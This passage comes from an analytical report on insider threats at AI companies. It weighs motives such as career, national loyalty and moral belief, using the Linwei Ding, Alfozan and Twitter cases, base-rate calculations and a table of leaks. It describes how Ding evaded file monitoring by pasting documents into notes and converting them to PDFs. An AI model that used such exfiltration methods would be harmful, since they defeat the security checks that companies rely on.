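These motives mix easily. A recruiter can start with patriotism, then offer a job, and use the family business as leverage only if both fail. Loyalty to a country is also different from loyalty to its government, and an exile may spend her life opposing the government of a country she loves.

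### Serving one's own government against the company

An insider may serve their own country rather than a foreign one. An American engineer who thinks her company has no right to refuse the Pentagon a model might copy the weights for an official. A Briton at Google DeepMind in London might do the same for the British government. Neither would feel like a traitor, and background checks on their loyalties would probably find nothing wrong.

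But her reasoning overlooks that governments have legal powers to demand things from companies, and that judges and voters can object to how officials use them. If officials haven't used those powers, she is making a decision for the state that it has not made itself. In American law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) draws a similar line. It protects an employee who gives an official a trade secret in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, not simply because the employee thinks the government ought to have the technology. But prosecutors could not charge her with economic espionage, because that offence requires a foreign beneficiary.

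There appears to be no public case of this kind at an AI company. The closest allegation comes from Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, who claimed in a 2022 whistleblower complaint that the Indian government had forced Twitter to put a government agent on its payroll. Twitter rejected the complaint as inaccurate.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains AI models, so he had authorised access to their designs. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts what he took into seven categories of trade secret, which cover Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer,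 and a custom network card. He is not accused of taking model weights.

He began copying on 21 May 2022. He pasted material from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This helped him escape immediate detection, probably because a system that monitors for confidential files may not recognise their contents in a new file. By the government's count, he transferred 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, over about a year, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

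Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, sent Ding emails about a job as its chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, with a bonus and shares on top:

12 × $14,800 ≈ $178,000 a year

The salary was probably no raise for a Google engineer, so the title and the shares may have attracted him more. He spent the next winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and was running it as chief executive while still employed at Google. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he circulated a Zhisuan document that claimed experience with Google's platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

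Google caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files during a trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Google found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before, only at the end of the month, after learning that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors there. Security footage then showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his office on three days when Ding was in China.

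### What the trial showed of Ding's motive

On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. The offence does not require loyalty to that government either, so it covers a thief who wants only money but knows that a foreign state will benefit, and it may not cover a patriot who steals for a private firm.

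The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described Ding's conduct as a betrayal of the country on behalf of China's government. Its best evidence of loyalty was his application, in late 2023, to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at an international level. This is weak evidence of what he felt, because people who apply for government money usually write what the government wants to read.

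The signs that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies also came too late. They dated from autumn 2023, but prosecutors had built their theft case on uploads they dated from May 2022 to April 2023. Prosecutors argued that he had planned to work with those bodies from the start, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August he threw out all seven espionage convictions and left the seven theft convictions in place.

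The judge's orders reveal more about Ding's motive than the verdict did. In June he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In his August order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that the evidence merely suggested that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer denied even the commercial plan at trial, saying that for months his client "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did".

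Ambition for a lucrative career in his home country fits this record best. The acquittal doesn't prove that Ding felt no loyalty to China, since a court decides only whether the evidence was sufficient. But everything he is known to have done with the files was for a company he would partly own, and there is no sign that he offered them to anyone for free.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement so that he could keep caring for his eight-year-old son. The judge found that request hard to reconcile with what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

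*US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, five Chinese entities in all. Sanctions don't require the proof that a criminal court does, so they add nothing to the evidence about his motive. He is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

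The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that a Chinese company receiving the files is not the same as the Chinese government receiving them. Security officials would answer that the government can demand whatever the company has. They may be right about the harm to the United States, but the government's power over the company doesn't show why the engineer took the files.

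### The Saudi agents at Twitter

The clearest precedent for a state using staff at an American technology company dates from 2014 and 2015, when, according to prosecutors, two Twitter employees looked up private data on critics of the Saudi government and passed it to the kingdom. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, allegedly opened the records of more than 6,000 users. Ahmad Abouammo, a citizen of the United States and Lebanon, allegedly opened those of two, one of them a critic with over a million followers. Prosecutors say the Saudis paid Abouammo $300,000 and gave him a luxury watch, according to Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case*.

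Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia in 2015, so no American court has examined his motive. A jury convicted Abouammo, and the payments suggest he did it for money. He served his sentence and left prison in June 2025. A year later the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying an invoice, because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong district. The ruling didn't affect his conviction for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to Internazionale's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026).

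A rule against hiring Saudis would not have kept out Abouammo, who isn't Saudi. It would also have excluded the many Saudis who criticize their government, the sort of people the kingdom was spying on.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, who is 35, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He has lived in the United States for about 15 years and has been a permanent resident since 2020. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) accuses him of installing an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the department, staff found the recorder on about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. The department also says the company's cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room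 on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there.

Another security camera image shows him planting a device on 5 October, according to the caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors allege there are about 160 hours of recordings. The first recorder was in the room for at most 72 hours, so if both figures are right, much of the audio must come from other devices or earlier dates.

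Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or theft, and they don't need to prove a motive. They raised the Saudi connection mainly to argue that he should stay in jail until trial.

Prosecutors say that Alfozan often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for an AI project in the kingdom. According to a court filing quoted in Freedom Bunker's *‘Once He Leaves, The Case Is Over’* (2026), the royal told him in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he answered "100", apparently agreeing. He reportedly added that he wouldn't leave until his shares had vested. The filing doesn't allege that the royal told him to plant the device or take anything. UA.News' *US court keeps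 former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that prosecutors also say he opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and searched an internal tool for meetings with a Saudi ministry and Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company. His phone allegedly held photographs of another recorder and of television panels elsewhere in OpenAI's offices.

Even if all of this is true, it fits more than one motive. He may have sent the messages out of affection for his country, or to keep a good job offer open until his shares vested. Waiting for the shares suggests that loyalty was not his only concern. There is no public allegation that anyone pressured his family or paid him for recordings.

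His defence describes him as an "overly curious tinkerer". The device, a thumb-sized hobbyist's board with a microphone, a detachable camera sensor and a memory card, gives that some support. Investigators found other electronics in his home, but his lawyers say these monitor heat, water use and the cat's litter box, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. A cheap board doesn't rule out a state's involvement, since a careful intelligence service might prefer parts that anyone can buy. No jury has heard either side's account yet, but if he did hide the device in a room where executives meet, curiosity about gadgets doesn't explain why.

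At first, Saudi Arabia's help worked against Alfozan. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets there for 12 October. His lawyers said that his wife's permission to stay in the United States was running out and that he was about to start parental leave. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque, asked whether Alfozan himself would be risking anything, and on 19 October kept him in jail.

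On 24 November Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. He must put up half, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). These terms seem to address the judge's earlier question, because Alfozan and his friends would lose the money if he fled. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the judge also cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. Alfozan's lawyer welcomed the decision and said he looked forward to defending the case, which should go to trial in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

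The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia give him an incentive to abandon the United States. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, and no ruling appears to be public yet. In the Twitter case, Alzabarah fled, as prosecutors fear Alfozan will. But prosecutors made the same argument about Abouammo in 2019, four judges in turn ordered his release, and he stayed to face trial.

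### How much nationality predicts

US AI companies don't publish figures on where their researchers come from. The closest substitute is from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, whose 2022 sample covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top researchers working at US institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The sample includes university researchers, and a first degree doesn't establish nationality, but the figures suggest that most of the leading researchers in the country came from abroad.

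The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions in 2025, a loss of about 2.3% a year. A researcher can stay without being loyal to an employer, or leave without having stolen anything, but one would expect more departures if many of them had come to collect secrets and go home.

The Justice Department has a figure that seems to point the other way. It says that about 80% of its economic-espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This counts beneficiaries, not the nationality of defendants, and it partly reflects where investigators look. Even so, suppose it does mean that researchers from China pose a much higher risk. Take a company with 1,000 researchers, 380 of them from China. Assume that each of the 380 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing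 for a state in a given year, and each of the others a 1 in 10,000 chance. These rates are made up, and the first is meant to be high. The expected number of thefts a year is

380 × 0.001 = 0.38 from the first group

620 × 0.0001 = 0.062 from the second

The first group would then account for 86% of the thefts, more than the department's 80%. Yet 999 of every 1,000 people in it would steal nothing that year. A company that refused to employ anyone in the group would lose 380 researchers to prevent one theft about every two and a half years, and some of the 380 would join its rivals. Even if the risk differed tenfold, which nobody has demonstrated, nationality would be nearly useless for judging any one person.

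Herbig's counts of American spies can't be used to work out the real rates. Nationality also doesn't show which of the four motives a person has. Ding and a colleague could have the same nationality and parents in the same city, yet one might be planning a start-up while the other fears a call from the police.

### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried organising prosecutions around a country. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so *MIT Technology Review* compiled its own list in December 2021, with 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded or been found guilty by then, though many cases were still open and some defendants were abroad.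 Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both economic espionage and trade-secret theft.

Some of the prosecutions were strong. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology from GE Aviation and other companies. Xu was a recruiter rather than an insider, and had posed as a host to invite the companies' engineers to give talks in China.

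Many of the later cases dealt with academics who had allegedly hidden Chinese ties on grant forms, and several collapsed. Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, was charged with defrauding NASA. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that, after a first jury could not agree, a judge acquitted him on every count in September 2021, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency. His lawyer said the FBI had "concocted a crime where one did not exist" under pressure to find Chinese espionage. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of the best-known convictions was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who would have passed a nationality filter because he was born in the United States. He had lied to officials about his links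 to a Chinese talent programme and hidden income from a university in Wuhan.

The initiative also affected scientists whom nobody had accused. Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Some 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The study also tracked scientists' moves using the addresses on their published papers. Departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the initiative began, and about two thirds of those who left went to China. The entire increase can't be attributed to the initiative, because the pandemic and China's own recruiting overlapped with this period. People who were already unhappy may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

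At the imaginary company, a rise of that size would matter more than the thefts. At 2.3% a year, about 9 of its 380 researchers from China leave US institutions in a normal year. If departures rose by 75%, another 6 or 7 would leave, compared with 0.38 expected thefts. Each would take years of experience in building models, which no security system can search for. They would not take files, so a thief might do more damage than any one of them, but a company that wants to keep its methods away from China has good reason to keep the people who know them.

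### What security officials reply

Officials have responded to these criticisms. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said in January 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese government efforts to steal information or technology, and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. He said the threat came from China's government, not from Chinese people or Chinese Americans, whom that government often targets. The next month Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, ended the initiative. He said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven its cases, but accepted that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful perception of bias. The department kept prosecuting such cases under a broader strategy that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea.

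The number of investigations is a better measure of the FBI's concern than of how much spying took place, since an investigation can find nothing. Officials can fairly answer that prosecutions understate the problem, because a company may not notice a theft or may choose not to report it. Google missed Ding's uploads for more than a year and a half. A false alarm about one engineer also does less harm than the loss of a decisive model, so officials may accept many more mistakes than a court would. That argument can justify closer attention to a person's access and conduct, but it is a weak reason to exclude a nationality, because the excluded researchers then help whoever hires them.

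Their best argument is that a state can coerce people who are loyal to their employer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a researcher with parents in Shanghai may have no safe way to refuse. She could be entirely loyal until someone threatens her parents. But her exposure depends more on where her family lives than on her citizenship. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai is much more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California.

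## Whether belief-driven insiders are more common in AI

AI companies' staff say a lot in public about what they believe, but this doesn't establish that these companies have more belief-driven insiders than other employers. That claim assumes both that strong beliefs are more common among AI staff and that these beliefs lead to more breaches, and either can be true without the other. A company may have many employees with strong beliefs and no breaches, because they can all say what they think. At another company, the only employee with strong beliefs may take its best model.

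### What AI staff believe

The largest public sign of belief among AI staff is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published that July. It warns that AI research may soon speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that research. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. By the autumn it had 1,386, according to a post by Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed.

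*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reprints Andrew Trask's comparison of early signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. At Anthropic 546 of 5,567 had signed (9.8%), at OpenAI 350 of 10,473 (3.3%), and at Google and its DeepMind laboratory 199 of 10,219 (1.9%). It also reprints Wang's guess that 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading companies had signed. That would require a combined workforce of only 14,000 to 17,000, but Trask found over 26,000 people at three of those companies. An estimate of 5% is closer, unless she meant only technical staff.

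A signature is also weak evidence of how strongly someone feels. The letter does not ask for a slowdown now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panic. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks the world is in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, who signed too. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies welcomed the letter, as Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

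The list leaves out people who thought the letter was too weak or too strong, or who feared that signing would hurt their careers or visas. thezvi notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is conspicuously missing and that the effort to collect names seems to have focused on senior staff. A rough comparison from outside the AI laboratories is the 2018 letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, which about 4,000 Google employees signed. Google's parent company had about 85,000 staff, so the share was again close to 5%. Those employees were opposing their managers.

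An earlier letter at OpenAI drew far more support. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They accused the board of undermining the company's mission. But OpenAI was also arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and many of them stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. The list of signatures does not show who signed out of belief in the mission, loyalty to Altman or concern for their savings. The few dozen who did not sign may have included some of those most worried about safety.

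For five days during that episode, most of the staff thought the company might fall apart, but there is no public sign that anyone left with the model weights.

Surveys include people who would never sign a letter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something as bad. Most respondents also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. On openness, a survey of 524 researchers that Baobao Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 found that a strong majority favoured reviewing AI research for possible harms before publication, which suggests that most did not want everything released. Neither survey covers the staff of the leading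 companies as a group. Many respondents were academics, many company researchers no longer publish, and only about 15% of those Grace's team contacted replied. Neither survey included a question about whether respondents would break a rule for their beliefs.

Public resignations come closer to action. David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, left in September 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic the same month and said the leading laboratories were "gaming with our lives", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports. No count includes people who resign quietly or who share the fear but stay.

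Strong beliefs about AI's dangers are therefore common in the field. It is unknown whether they are more common than strong beliefs about war among defence engineers, or about animals among laboratory vets, because nobody seems to have asked people in AI and in these other professions comparable questions.

### The public cases

The table lists the main public cases since 2021 in which someone with authorised access to a general AI developer's models or secrets broke, or allegedly broke, its rules. It leaves out resignations, protected reports and break-ins by outsiders.

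| Case | Act | Motive | Evidence for the motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake Lemoine, Google, 2022 | Published a chatbot's transcript and shared documents | Belief that the model was sentient | Strong: his own account | Google dismissed him |
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Copied more than 1,000 files | Career and profit in China | Strong: the trial record and the judge's findings | 12 months minus a day in prison; he is appealing |
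| LLaMA leak, Meta, 2023 | Posted model weights | Unknown | None | Nobody has publicly identified the leaker |
| Miqu leak, a Mistral customer, 2024 | Posted model weights | Unknown; Mistral's chief executive said "over-enthusiastic" | Weak | No public penalty |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Shared a document with outsiders | Possibly concern about AI's dangers | Disputed: he says the document was harmless | OpenAI dismissed him |
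| Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | Allegedly leaked information | Unknown | None: he seems to have given no public account | OpenAI dismissed him |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Allegedly sabotaged model training | Grievance over resources | Weak: the company's account; he reportedly denied responsibility | ByteDance dismissed and sued him |
| xAI engineer, 2025 | Allegedly took secrets when leaving for OpenAI | Career | Weak: his former employer's allegation | xAI sued him; no finding against him appears to be public |
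| Anthropic contractor, 2026 | Reportedly helped a chat group reach the Mythos model | Unknown | None | None public |
| Three OpenAI safety researchers, 2026 | Allegedly mishandled sensitive information | Possibly concern about safety | Disputed: they deny wrongdoing | OpenAI dismissed them |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Allegedly hid an audio recorder | Career, money or loyalty to Saudi Arabia | Untested: he has pleaded not guilty | Free on bond when last reported, with a trial due in January |

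Of these eleven cases, only Lemoine's was clearly about belief. Career was the main motive in two, if xAI is right about its engineer. Grievance was the main motive in one, if ByteDance is right about its intern. Money alone explains none of them, though Katherine Herbig, who classified the motives of American spies, has no category for career and would probably have put Ding under money. In four cases the motive is unknown. In two, OpenAI dismissed people who were known for their worries about AI and who say they did nothing wrong.

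Alfozan's prosecutors have not settled on a motive. They wrote that he may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, "or both", according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

Belief could therefore account for as few as one of the eleven cases, or as many as eight if it motivated every unknown and disputed case. Herbig's figure for divided loyalties among recent American spies, 36%, would be four of eleven. That falls within the range, but the range is so wide that most other figures would too.

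The table probably overstates how common belief is as a motive, compared with career. People who act on conviction often publish their side of the story, and reporters follow disputes about AI safety closely. An engineer who takes files to her next job keeps quiet, and her old employer may prefer to settle. Mint reports that OpenAI and Apple are in court over claims that poached employees took confidential files. Such claims are hard to prove. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of stealing its secrets, and xAI can't file it again, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. The judge held that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer in the case to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Extending the table to self-driving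 cars would add more career cases, such as that of Anthony Levandowski, who pleaded guilty in 2020 to taking a trade secret from Google before he started a company that Uber bought.

However, the table misses what may be the most common kind of disclosure, leaks to the press. The November 2026 Reuters story about OpenAI's security, which NDTV carried, relies on five people familiar with the company's practices. Mint's description of OpenAI's internal security training also comes from unnamed people. Some of these people may have left the company, and some may have broken no rule. But if even a few were current employees talking without permission, such leaks are far more frequent than eleven cases in five years would imply. Some of the sources presumably talked because they believed the public ought to know.

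### What the rates can show

Comparing rates would be fairer. Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is publicly known to have committed any of the most serious acts (theft, sabotage or spying) out of belief, though evidence at Alfozan's trial could change that.

A clean record doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Let r be the chance that one employee commits such an act in a year, and n the number of employee-years without a case. The chance of a record that clean is (1 − r)^n. Setting it at 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

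(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 employee-years, the limit would be 3 in 10,000. Trask's headcounts allow a slightly better figure. Treat them as one year's work by 26,259 people:

3 ÷ 26,259 ≈ 114 per million a year

For government secrets, Herbig counted 67 Americans who began spying in the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, of whom 24 acted mainly from divided loyalties. She did not count how many people had access. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, put the number of clearance holders at about 2.4 million in 2009, leaving out some intelligence staff. The Director of National Intelligence counted 5.1 million people eligible for access in 2013 and 4.2 million in 2015. With an assumed average of 3.5 million, the yearly rates are

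67 ÷ (26 × 3.5 million) ≈ 0.7 per million for all motives

24 ÷ (26 × 3.5 million) ≈ 0.26 per million for divided loyalties

Any average from 2.5 to 5 million clearances gives a rate for all motives of about 0.5 to 1 per million, so the uncertainty about clearances hardly matters. The uncertainty about AI staff is much larger, because their clean record is compatible with their never doing such things and with their doing them more than 400 times as often as cleared Americans. The three companies would need more than 400 years without a case at their present size to bring the upper limit down to the government's rate. Earlier years without a case lower the limit only a little, because the companies were much smaller.

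Counting disclosures as well gives a different picture. Lemoine's case means the AI total is no longer zero. If the three companies have had 50,000 employee-years since 2021, which is a guess, one case is a rate of 20 per million. Chance alone could produce one case from a true rate anywhere between about 0.5 and 111 per million. On the government's side, the espionage database is the wrong comparison, because few leakers reach it. A better one is the 153 leaks that agencies referred to the Justice Department in the four years to 2009. With 2.4 million clearance holders, that is

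153 ÷ (4 × 2.4 million) ≈ 16 per million a year

The two rates are close, and neither is reliable. The 153 referrals include leaks made for any motive, and the AI rate is based on one person, Lemoine. Adding Aschenbrenner and the three researchers dismissed in 2026 would raise the AI rate to 100 per million, but this assumes that OpenAI is right about what they did and that they acted on belief. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whose account of these four dismissals one accepts.

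More data of the same kind would not solve the other problems with this comparison. The government had vetted most of the people in Herbig's database before giving them access, while AI companies have vetted most staff far less thoroughly. Herbig's database also counts only crimes, while the AI record counts disclosures that break a company's contract, many of which are not crimes.

### How much goes unseen

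Both rates also exclude breaches that nobody noticed, and AI companies may detect a smaller share of breaches than governments do. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. The single year of work in the rule-of-three calculation is more recent than that, so it may include breaches that nobody has found yet. If the companies detect only one breach in five, the upper limit rises from 114 to about 570 per million. Rapid hiring makes the undercounting worse, because most employee-years at these companies are recent and there has been less time to discover breaches in them.

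Reports of lax security go back several years. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, interviewed insiders at the leading laboratories. According to The Washington Times (2024), it heard of staff taking laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work on models. A security official at one laboratory reportedly had no worries about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own. This was a mistake, because thieves have good reason to hide what they took, and a lack of detected theft does not show that none occurred. Gladstone did not name its sources or the laboratories, and it gave no public evidence for one of its founders' claims, that American work was "being stolen on a routine basis". Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously.

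The Reuters reporting from November 2026 is more detailed but covers only one company. Besides the shared code that so many staff could read, three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, the closed-off environments where researchers test new models. Employees often changed the tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for weaknesses. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is too intense. In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

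Open systems also make it harder to tell what causes breaches. An engineer at a bank may feel as strongly as one at an AI company, but her belief won't lead to a breach if the bank's systems stop her from copying anything. Even if someone proved that AI companies suffer more breaches, the reason might be that more people have access to their secrets. A company could restrict that access without learning what anyone believes.

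### Whether a mission holds people or turns them

The counts can't settle whether belief-driven insiders are more common at AI companies, but the way these companies recruit might make a difference. Most of the leading ones offer recruits a mission as well as a salary, and research on other workplaces suggests that this could make such insiders either more or less common.

The closest study is *The Call of the Wild* (2009), for which Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed zookeepers and then surveyed 982 of them. Keepers who saw the work as a calling were more willing to put up with low pay and unpaid hours. They also held their zoo to a higher standard and were quicker to suspect managers of neglecting their duty to the animals. In an earlier paper, Bunderson and Thompson had argued that an employer that offers its staff a cause breaks a promise if it abandons that cause, even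 if it pays them on time. OpenAI made such a promise in 2023, when it pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team doing this research, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

Leike resigned and said why, and most people who feel betrayed seem to do nothing worse than that. Sandra Robinson and Denise Rousseau (1994) followed 128 business graduates and found that 55% thought their employer had broken a promise within about two years of hiring them. If broken promises usually led to theft, stolen company secrets would be far more common. Broken promises change how people feel much more reliably than what they do. A 2007 review of 51 studies by Hao Zhao and colleagues found that people who felt cheated were less satisfied, less committed and keener to leave,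 but it did not show that they actually left more often.

Moral conviction may be more dangerous than disappointment, because it weakens the authority of whoever makes the rules. In *Limits on Legitimacy* (2009), Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court ruled on Oregon's assisted-suicide law. People with strong moral convictions about assisted suicide judged the ruling by whether it matched those convictions, and their earlier trust in the Court made little difference. An AI company can likewise expect that an employee who thinks a release is immoral won't accept the decision just because a fair committee made it.

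An experiment by Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler, *Moral Spillovers* (2008), comes even closer to theft. Participants who had read about a legal verdict that offended their moral convictions were more likely to keep a pen the researchers had lent them. But keeping a pen doesn't risk a career or a prison sentence, and the pen had nothing to do with the verdict. The experiment is therefore better evidence that anger weakens people's respect for rules than that conviction drives them to serious acts.

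### Open debate

Employees who can criticise their company in public, as Tomek Korbak did while he worked at OpenAI, have less need to leak. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because discussion produces ideas. This culture comes from universities, where researchers routinely share unfinished work.

The same habit can make disclosure feel normal. If colleagues discuss methods with outside evaluators every week, a researcher may not notice when she shares too much. According to KJZZ, Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property. In their open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three dismissed researchers say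 they served the company's mission and kept to its norms at the time. They asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside groups. If their account is right, their case should be classed as one of unclear rules, not belief. A company with vague rules will also record more belief-driven breaches than one with clear rules and the same staff.

A sudden end to openness may be riskier than either openness or secrecy. Staff who joined a company because they could speak freely would lose both the freedom they were promised and a permitted way to raise concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Wang said the message to her former colleagues was that they could be next. OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, and said it needs "a high degree of trust" to do its work, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI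 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whichever side is right, employees who believe Wang will be less likely to take their next concern to a manager.

### Shares and job offers

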